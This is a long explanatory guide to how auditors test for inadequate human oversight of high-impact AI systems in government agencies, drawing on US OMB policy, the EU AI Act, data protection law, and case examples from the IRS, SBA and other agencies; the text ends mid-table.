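# Signs of inadequate human oversight of high-impact AI systems, and how auditors test for them

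## What human oversight requires and what an auditor can observe of it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and step in when its output could do harm. Government agencies and companies use such systems to recommend who should keep a benefit, get a job interview or receive a loan, and which hospital patients need attention first. Laws and internal policies usually require these organisations to keep people in charge, which is easy to do on paper. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes cases in which people had a formal supervisory role but could do little with it.

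Auditors have to judge human oversight from indirect evidence because they cannot observe a reviewer's thinking. They can examine the screen the reviewer works from, the account's permissions, the time the roster allows for review, the reasons recorded in the file and what happened to the case afterwards. To interpret this evidence, they need to know what effective oversight consists of and which rules require it.

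### High-impact AI

The term comes from US federal policy. OMB, the White House budget office, defined it in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which governs the use of AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
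- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, among them high-value property and sensitive or classified government information.

The EU's AI Act calls many of the same systems "high-risk." An auditor can treat "high-impact" and "high-risk" as interchangeable for most purposes, but not when citing a legal duty.

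Under the memorandum, a use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), written by the director of the government's personnel office, addresses an argument that organisations are tempted to make, that the AI only advises if a person takes the final decision. In Kupor's reading, which covers federal recruitment, an official's formal approval does not by itself exempt a use. If an official independently reviews the record and reaches a conclusion from it, the AI output may well be less than a principal basis for the decision. But if officials in practice ratify the output without that review, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The quality of the review therefore helps to decide which rules apply.

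At a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system recommends stopping payment on 12,000 claims every month. Twenty caseworkers share the work of confirming or rejecting these recommendations. The agency gives each caseworker 90 minutes a day to review 30 cases, or 3 minutes per case. The team therefore reviews 600 cases a day and finishes all 12,000 in 20 working days, with each caseworker deciding 600 cases a month.

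The agency is invented, but its use of AI is ordinary. OMB also listed uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on continued eligibility for ongoing benefits. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an archived copy of the memorandum, contains the full list.

### Oversight and its three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

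The word "deliberate" matters for an audit. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight does not arise incidentally. Someone has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. A clerk who happens to notice odd results is useful but does not provide oversight in this sense.

They also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, error detection, they spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. At the highest, synergy, they correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, so that people and system together do better than either would alone. The invented agency needs at least error detection, but that isn't enough, because a caseworker who rejected all 600 recommendations in a month would catch every error the system made but also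 keep paying every claim that ought to end.

Oversight usually needs at least three layers, which Gaube and colleagues illustrate from hospital radiology:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system over many cases. A system designer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and eventually retrains the model.
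- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

In the invented agency, the 20 caseworkers form the real-time layer of oversight, and each sees one claim at a time. If the system began to flag twice as many claims from one district, no caseworker would be well placed to notice, but anyone with the monthly totals could see it quickly. The EDPS limited its briefing to real-time oversight because a person can still prevent the harm at that stage. That is a fair reason to begin an audit with the caseworkers, but the audit should also examine aggregate data, because some errors are visible only there.

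### Four conditions, and what shows when one is missing

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have causal power, meaning that some available action would avert a given risk; self-control, meaning that they can actually carry out that action; epistemic access, meaning that they know the risk is there and which action helps; and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to help. The paper derives these conditions from the aim of reducing risk, since a person can reliably avert a risk only if all four hold.

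Causal power is the power to change the outcome. Reviewers lack it when they have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a decision that nobody in the workplace acts on. Sterz and colleagues distinguish these from real but unattractive options, like halting a production line. An auditor can look for outcomes that follow the AI's recommendation even though the reviewer rejected it, or for rejections that take effect only if a manager agrees, which managers never do. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS.

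Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about the decision at hand: what the system is doing, where it tends to go wrong, and what an intervention would lead to. Gaube and colleagues break this condition into questions an auditor can ask almost word for word. Do the overseers have the right information? Can they detect the relevant cues in it? Do they interpret those cues correctly? Where the answer is no, the auditor may find a screen that shows the recommendation without the documents behind it, written reasons that repeat the system's own phrases, or reviewers who cannot name any kind of case the system handles badly. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and sometimes followed it uncritically.

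Human oversight also requires enough time. The caseworkers in the invented agency have 3 minutes to open a claim, read it, decide and record the decision. Whether that is enough depends on the length of the file, and an auditor can check by timing the work.

A person with self-control can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. Auditors can look for decisions that get faster and faster through a session, long unbroken runs of approvals, and reviewers who do something else while reviewing. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised the driver's distraction and also found that Uber's design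 did too little to ensure she was overseeing the car.

The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to do the job properly. Evidence that this condition is not met is usually in targets, bonus schemes and staff guidance, and seldom in case files. For instance, managers may count cases closed but not errors caught. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices over the differences. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that prioritised volume over accuracy. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts the explanation will satisfy anyone, may not override.

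*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that drew on workshops and the theory of work design, found its recommendations in line with these four conditions. The EDPS adopted the conditions but replaced self-control with agency, the reviewer's ability to override the system when appropriate. The original wording suits an auditor better, because an ability to override is hard to tell apart from causal power, and without self-control the conditions would no longer cover tired or bored reviewers.

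Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says, can affect more than one of the conditions. Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition from psychology, in which people use the system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer who does this stops looking for contrary evidence and so loses epistemic access. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can develop into what psychologists call learned carelessness, which looks more like a failure of self-control or of intention. The bias is most likely when the system performs well, because it is then rational for reviewers to direct their attention elsewhere. Improving the system may therefore not make oversight easier, since reviewers will be less attentive when the remaining errors occur.

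Experience offers limited protection against following wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and veterans. People also override correct outputs out of distrust or overconfidence, so an auditor should not assume that more overrides mean better oversight.

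Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A caseworker who lacks one of them is therefore not responsible in that sense for a wrongly stopped payment, regardless of the job description. This affects how an auditor words a finding, because most of the signs above point first to the people who designed the job.

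### The rules an auditor can measure against

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. An auditor therefore needs a criterion, meaning a rule, standard or internal policy to compare the audit's findings with.

For US federal agencies the main one is the set of seven minimum practices in M-25-21. For every high-impact use, agencies must:

1. test the system before deployment;
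2. complete an impact assessment, which includes comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development and a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
3. monitor performance and adverse effects, with periodic human review where feasible;
4. train and assess the system's operators, in a way specific to that system;
5. ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable;
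6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document these practices. An agency that does not comply must safely stop using the AI function, unless the use is a limited pilot or has a formal waiver.

The fifth practice, on oversight, sets no maximum caseload and does not define "suitable" oversight, so an auditor who relied on it alone could not call 3 minutes a case a violation. The fourth is easier to test, because the agency either trained its operators on this particular system or did not. The firmest criterion is often the organisation's own commitment. If the agency promised in its impact assessment that a caseworker would read the whole file before stopping a payment, the auditor can hold it to that.

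The EU's AI Act is more specific and divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. Article 26(2), on the Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority corresponds roughly to causal power, and competence and training to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have no clear counterpart in either article, so a volume target like Robodebt's would be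 hard to challenge on this wording alone.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Two signatures on one form would not show separate verification if the second person merely countersigned the first. The rule does not cover benefit decisions, and it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

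None of these duties applies to the invented agency yet, even if it is in the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems that public authorities use, which matters for agencies with older software. Until the relevant date, an auditor can use Articles 14 and 26 as a benchmark of good practice but cannot report a breach of them.

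Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. European data protection authorities say in joint guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside this rule, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22, so an auditor should check which text was in force on the date of the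 decisions under review.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new articles allow such decisions more freely than EU law does, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. An organisation that counts its caseworkers' clicks as meaningful involvement has little reason to build these safeguards. If the clicks turn out to be meaningless, it has been taking solely automated decisions without the safeguards, which can put it in breach.

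Technical standards may eventually give auditors more detailed guidance. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 42105, their guidance on human oversight of AI systems. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. In a guide revised in December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), described that standard as still under development. The guide is not binding, but one of its two running examples is a system that grants public aid. Draft wording can change before publication, so an auditor who cites a draft should give its version and treat it as advice.

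### From a sign to a conclusion

Nearly everything an auditor can observe about oversight is an indicator, which raises the probability that oversight has failed but does not prove it. How much an indicator raises that probability depends on how often it also appears where oversight works.

The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers leave the "reasons" field blank in 80% of offices where oversight has failed, and in 40% of offices where it works, because some good offices keep their notes elsewhere. A blank field is then twice as common among the failures, so finding one doubles the odds that oversight has failed. An auditor who began at odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, moves to 2 to 3, or 40%, which justifies little more than further investigation. Now suppose the auditor searches for notes elsewhere and finds none, and that this combination of a blank field and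 no other notes occurs in 70% of the failed offices and 5% of the sound ones. It is 14 times as common among the failures, so the odds become 14 to 3, a probability of about 82%, with most of the increase coming from ruling out the innocent explanation.

Auditors also separate two kinds of test. A design test checks whether a control would work if everyone followed it. In the invented agency, the auditor could log in to a test copy of the system with a caseworker's permissions, reject a recommendation and see whether the payment continues. An operating test checks whether the control did work over a period. For that, the auditor would sample claims that caseworkers rejected in the last quarter and trace whether the money went out. If the design fails, an operating test adds little, because the control wouldn't work even if staff followed it. If the design is sound, the auditor still has to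 test whether the control works in practice. Checking the contents of an oversight policy tests design at most. Accountants who report on service companies make the same distinction. Their "type 1" reports cover design at a given date, and their "type 2" reports also cover operation over a period.

Who carries out the audit affects which of these tests are possible. Internal auditors have the easiest access and can return every year, but they work for the organisation they examine. Public audit offices, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States or the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom, report to the legislature and can examine both whether a programme works and whether it is lawful. Regulators can order changes and often impose fines, but many of their cases start from a complaint about one person's treatment, which reveals little about a system that handles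 12,000 decisions a month. Outside assessors have specialist skills, but their contract limits what they can see, and the organisation under examination usually pays them.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the operators as well as the software. It says these audits should examine how much operators rely on the system's output, whether they see it before or after forming their own view, whether the interface and the available time allow them to intervene, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge the system.

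## Which systems are covered, and which have been excused

An audit of human oversight starts with a list of systems. Organisations assign reviewers, training and appeals only to systems they know about and have classed as high-impact, so a system outside that group can run for years with nobody watching it. This usually happens because the organisation leaves the system out of the inventory, classes it as not high-impact, keeps it going as a "pilot", gives it a waiver, or runs it under an exception that managers keep renewing.

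An exception is any permission, recorded or not, to run a system without a control that would otherwise apply. A waiver is a formal exception that only an authorized official can grant. All five routes have legitimate uses, so the auditor has to check whether the stated reason fits the facts.

### Missing from the inventory

US law requires federal agencies to list their AI uses and publish the list every year. An auditor should also ask for the internal list, because the public one can be much shorter. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), counted 126 active uses on the agency's internal list in June 2025. The IRS could withhold 65 of them from the public list as sensitive or as research.

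To find systems missing from the inventory, the auditor has to start from other sources and check whether the systems found there are listed. Sampling the inventory only tests whether its existing entries are accurate. The most useful sources are purchase records, software logs of the AI services that staff accounts connect to, and interviews with the people who do the work. Asking them "Does anything on your screen give you a score, a ranking or a draft?" works better than asking whether they use AI, because many won't know.

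The IRS officials in charge of the contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities partly with biometrics, told GAO they had been unaware that the company used AI to do so. GAO also found that the agency's AI inventory omitted several contracted tools that the Criminal Investigation unit used to gather online information for criminal cases. IRS policy required staff to report all AI, but the officials responsible for the missing tools thought the governance process did not apply to contracted ones. The investigators also worried about revealing their methods to outsiders. To address that concern, GAO suggested listing the tools briefly in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate, restricted one.

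As of May 2025, the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI. Procurement officials warned that keyword searches could miss systems because contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology, but an official who had tried such a search thought it feasible. An auditor may find more systems by adding product names and phrases like "risk score" or "anomaly detection" to the search terms, then asking suppliers in writing whether their products use AI.

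Auditors can also use two independent searches to estimate roughly how many systems both missed. Suppose purchase records turn up 12 AI systems and interviews turn up 10, with 8 on both lists. The interviews found two-thirds of the systems in the purchase records. If they found two-thirds of all systems, the total is about 15. The two lists together name 14, so about one system is still missing. This estimate tends to be too low because prominent systems are likely to appear on both lists.

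The auditor should then compare successive inventories. Of the uses on the IRS's internal list, 43 had begun before August 2022, when the agency first published an inventory, but were not added to the list until 2023 or later. Work on a tool that looks for insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022, but the tool was not listed until June 2025. Systems can also gain new uses without getting new entries. The IRS had developed one tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now used it to choose returns for risk-based audits, but a single entry covered all three uses. IRS officials objected that the uses shared a goal, but GAO pointed out that separate entries would let the agency judge whether each use was high-impact.

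Some systems can be missing from an agency's list for innocent reasons. Under federal guidance, agencies were to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024, so a system could drop off the list without any change in its use. M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and its definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. For each system that has disappeared from the list, the auditor should ask for the record of its removal and check the logs to see whether staff still use it.

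The remaining gaps at the IRS had more to do with capacity. GAO found that 62 entries each had at least one quality problem, and that nearly 10% of uses lacked basic information on their status, such as whether they were in development or in operation. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which GAO listed as open pending an update due in autumn 2026.

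### Classed as not high-impact

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) lets an agency rebut the presumption that a use on OMB's list is high-impact, but an appropriate official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer must track these determinations centrally and supply them to OMB on request, and may reverse them at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification, as far as law and policy allow. If it has made none, it must say so publicly.

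The auditor should therefore request the written determination. If the agency treats a use in a presumed category as not high-impact and has no determination, that is already a finding. If there is one, the auditor should test it by having two people who haven't seen the agency's answer classify the use separately. Both read a description of the workflow covering what the system produces, who receives it, and what happens to the affected person if the official does nothing further. They then compare their answers with the agency's.

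It makes sense for auditors to classify again every use in the categories presumed to be high-impact, and only a sample of the rest. But even if 30 randomly chosen classifications all prove correct, the true error rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level.

Most disputes are about whether the AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision. Kupor, in the August 2026 memo on federal hiring from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), treats four common uses as generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring. The exemption for evaluating applicants depends on an official's independent review, and an agency loses it if the official's reasons for an adverse decision merely restate the AI's.

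OPM defends the memo by arguing that agencies had been too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr argues that a personnel officer who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while others benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In his example, software that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé supports a decision without becoming its basis, provided the official considers the whole application.

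Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but disagreed with some of the conclusions. He told Alder (2026) in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being labeled high-impact. One of his examples was applicant evaluation, where summaries and recommendations are likely to influence who gets the job. He noted that the label would not ban such tools but would require safeguards.

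Both sides agree that a nominal review should not exempt a system, but they disagree about how far to trust a review that an agency describes on paper. Anex-Ries has the stronger point for an auditor, because an agency that classes a tool as not high-impact no longer has to apply the minimum practices, including the training and monitoring that would help show whether officials really review the record. Kupor's model wording partly meets this objection by committing the agency to revisit the classification if an audit shows that the review controls do not work as documented. An auditor should treat a classification that rests on human review as provisional until an operating test confirms the review. The audit criterion is still M-25-21, because Kupor describes the assessments as OPM's views and not official OMB determinations.

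The invented benefits agency could not easily use this argument. Its system falls into a presumed category, so it would have to show that its caseworkers reach their own conclusions from each claimant's file in 3 minutes.

### Kept as a pilot

OMB exempts pilot programs that meet four conditions from the minimum practices. The pilot must be of limited scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the minimum practices where practicable.

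The auditor should request the certification, look for an end date and a cap on the number of cases, and compare both with the system's logs. The auditor should also check whether the system's outputs have already affected real people. OMB sets no numerical limit, but a pilot that produced 12,000 recommendations a month, like the invented agency's system, would be hard to call limited. A long pilot can still be sound, because errors that occur in one case in a thousand take many cases to measure. A team that can show how it calculated the sample it needs has a good reason to continue.

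A fraud-detection project at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, illustrates three of the ways a system can escape coverage. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the SBA published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses that officials described as far from full implementation. Yet FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that the SBA had deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans by 2021. The SBA later discontinued that tool, and its 2026 inventory identified no high-impact uses.

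In January 2026, the SBA placed an order worth up to $300,000 with the software company Palantir. The contract database HigherGov lists it as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". The agency expanded the work in July, and *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) described the new deployment as formalising the pilot.

In a September 2026 advisory, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had left a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

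The managers' position is arguable. In July SBA (2026) described the software as a way to flag anomalies and speed up investigations, so people may still make the decisions that affect borrowers. An auditor could settle this by checking whether the SBA suspended any borrowers with flagged loans before someone had examined the evidence. The inspector general has a much stronger case on procedure. OMB's list includes the detection of fraudulent use of government services, so the SBA should have recorded the managers' view in a written determination. The inventory should also include pilots, whatever their classification. The SBA had no way of identifying high-impact uses, so its report that it had none carries little weight. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to identify such uses.

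### Given a waiver

The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices, including human oversight, for a specific system. OMB allows this if meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must give the reason in writing and base it on a risk assessment of that system in its context, and cannot delegate the decision to a subordinate.

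An agency that grants or revokes a waiver must report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days. The chief AI officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The agency must also publish a summary and justification, with the same qualification as for determinations.

An auditor can request the written decision, the risk assessment, each yearly certification and the report to OMB, and check the dates and signatures against these rules. It is harder to check whether the stated obstacle exists. If the agency waived operator training because it would interrupt a critical service, the auditor can ask how long the training takes and whether other staff could cover. Some waivers are easy to justify. For example, a hospital might reasonably keep using a diagnostic tool while an independent review is late,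 if withdrawing the tool would put patients at greater risk. Even then, the auditor should check what the agency does in place of the missing practice. Kupor's model waiver request includes a list of such compensating controls.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline for documenting the minimum practices, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares their answers with their published inventories.

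| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
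| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on an appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Reported no terminations; published an inventory without risk levels |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact; recorded one waiver |
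| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

NASA's case shows why an auditor should compare an agency's statement with its own inventory. When a system doesn't comply, OMB asks for retirements like those at Veterans Affairs, but the auditor should check the logs to confirm that staff have stopped using the system.

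Reclassification close to a deadline deserves more suspicion because it removes the duty without changing the system, though it can also correct an earlier mistake. The two Energy Department uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which are general office tools for drafting and summarising. They may never have been a principal basis for decisions about anyone. The auditor should ask whether staff now use the tool differently, whether new facts about it have emerged, or whether only the label has changed.

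The Energy Department waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. This waiver is odder because the department also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement did not apply. Either the waiver was unnecessary or somebody doubted the classification, and the written justification should show which.

Homeland Security was among the agencies with no update. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that excuse, because the agencies had known the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries added that the agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

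The deadline also passed without full compliance at the IRS. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, report 2026-208-059 of the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, is the primary source for September 2026 news reports about unassessed AI risks there. Targeted News Service dates it to 24 September. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS was by then using AI for hundreds of purposes.

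*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general examined how the IRS had documented its data checks. One of five cases had documents outlining the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. IRS managers said that staff had carried out the checks but had not made it a priority to document or standardise them. This innocent explanation is plausible, and the inspector general's interviews supported it, but it does not cover the impact assessments. The IRS said it would complete those for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", seven months after the deadline. For any system without an assessment, the auditor next asks whether the IRS stopped using it or held a waiver.

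### Run under repeated exceptions

A single exception can be a good sign, because it means somebody noticed that a control was not working, asked for permission to continue, and set a date for the repair. Repeated exceptions to the same control suggest that the organisation has become used to working without it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights, but they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and continued to fly. Each judgement became the baseline for the next, so damage that the design did not allow for gradually came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

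She found that the people involved had largely followed the rules, which makes the pattern hard to detect by checking one file at a time. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, and a manager waived it for each of the six shuttle flights before Challenger's last. An auditor who examined only one of those waivers might have found the paperwork in order.

A run of exceptions without an accident is also less reassuring than it seems. If working without a control causes serious harm in one period out of 50, six periods in a row would still pass without such harm about 89% of the time. The managers who renew the exception would probably have seen nothing to warn them.

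To measure the pattern, the auditor needs the exception register and the original requests, including any that officials refused. Email and meeting notes may reveal permissions that never reached the register. Three figures are useful:

- **Repeat share** is the proportion of exceptions granted in a period that renew an earlier one.
- **Age against the time limit** should run from the day the organisation first excused the control. If each renewal restarts the clock, every entry can look as if it is within the limit.
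- **Common cause** is the share of exceptions that have the same underlying reason, such as a vacant post or a missing software feature.

The invented benefits agency granted 24 exceptions in a year, and 15 of them were renewals, a repeat share of 62.5%. Its policy limits an exception to 90 days. The median age was 210 days, so at least half of the exceptions had lasted more than twice the limit. An exception needs at least two renewals to reach 210 days. If the register lists only one, the system ran without permission for part of that time.

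These figures justify further work but do not prove that oversight failed. One late software update could account for many of the renewals if the agency files a separate request for each office. A 90-day limit may also be unrealistic for repairs that depend on an outside supplier. The auditor should group the requests by cause and compare successive versions of each one. New evidence, a temporary safeguard and a firm delivery date suggest that somebody is managing the problem, while a request in which only the date has changed suggests that nobody looked at the problem again.

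If most of the agency's renewals cite a shortage of trained caseworkers, for example, another 90 days will not help unless the agency is recruiting or reducing the caseload. M-25-21 requires agencies to certify each waiver yearly but does not limit how many times they can do so. The auditor can ask managers what event would end each exception. If they cannot name one, the agency has in effect removed the control permanently, and a senior official should have to approve that decision openly.

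## Testing whether anyone is responsible

Once an auditor knows which systems need human oversight, they find out who provides it. An organisation can have a policy, a committee and a trained team and still have nobody responsible for noticing when the system starts to go wrong.

### How duties lose their owners

Some duties never had an owner. Project teams write procedures such as "outputs will be monitored monthly" without saying who will do the monitoring, so everyone who reads them can assume it is someone else's job.

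Other duties lose their owner later. When an employee leaves, the personnel office may close the account without telling the people who keep the AI documentation, so the old name stays there. Or when a post falls vacant during a hiring freeze, colleagues may take over only the urgent work, such as the cases that arrive each morning, and drop the monitoring of overall performance because it has no daily deadline.

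Managers often give a duty to a committee because it affects several departments. If the committee has no charter (a document that sets out its members, powers and meeting schedule), its members can't easily tell that a meeting is overdue. Even when only two people share a duty, neither may take responsibility for it. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds for overseeing a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

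Responsibility can also be unclear between companies. A deployer may believe the provider checks the system's accuracy, while the provider waits for the deployer to report errors. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign when different actors control the model, the interface, the integration and the daily operation. The auditor should look in the contract for a clause on who compares the system's outputs with what later turned out to be true. A clause that only guarantees the system's availability doesn't cover this.

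Some owners lack a budget or authority, usually because a senior manager added the duty to a junior colleague's existing job. Owners can also have conflicting aims. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the federal AI policy calls chief AI officers "change agents and AI advocates" and also makes them responsible for mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI. One person can do both, but the auditor should ask whether that person has ever delayed or refused a use of AI.

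Finally, a system may run even though no one has signed to accept its risk. This can happen when the system launches before the paperwork is finished, or when each manager thinks the one above should sign. OMB requires this signature for high-impact uses, and its date also matters. An apparent draft of the policy, published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025), puts an independent review before the acceptance of risk. An official who signed before the review accepted the risk without seeing the reviewer's comments.

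### Six duties and a name for each

Auditors first list the oversight duties and ask the organisation to name one person responsible for each, with a deputy for absences. Most high-impact systems need someone to approve the use, review cases, watch overall performance, receive alarms, stop the system and answer appeals.

The hospital example from Gaube and colleagues shows what a good answer looks like. A radiologist corrects individual outputs, and a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many of them. A governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues also note that one person can fill several of these roles. This is often unavoidable in a small organisation, but the official who approved a system should not be the only person monitoring its performance.

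An organisation fails this test if a duty is assigned to no one, to a group, or to someone who has left. A job title is acceptable instead of a name if staffing records show who held the job on the dates under review.

The second test is to interview the named people separately, along with a few frontline staff, and compare their answers. Concrete questions work best:

- Who would notice if the system began to flag twice as many people from one district?
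- Who could switch it off on a Friday evening?
- When did you last do this yourself, and what did you find?

A duty fails the test if two people name different holders, if the supposed holder didn't know about it, or if the holder can't point to any record of carrying it out. Frontline staff don't need to know every holder's name, as long as they know which number to call and someone there answers.

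The table shows the results at the invented benefits agency.

| Duty | Name in the agency's documents | What the interviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | Deputy director | Everyone named her, and she had signed |
| Review cases | The caseworker on each claim | Everyone agreed |
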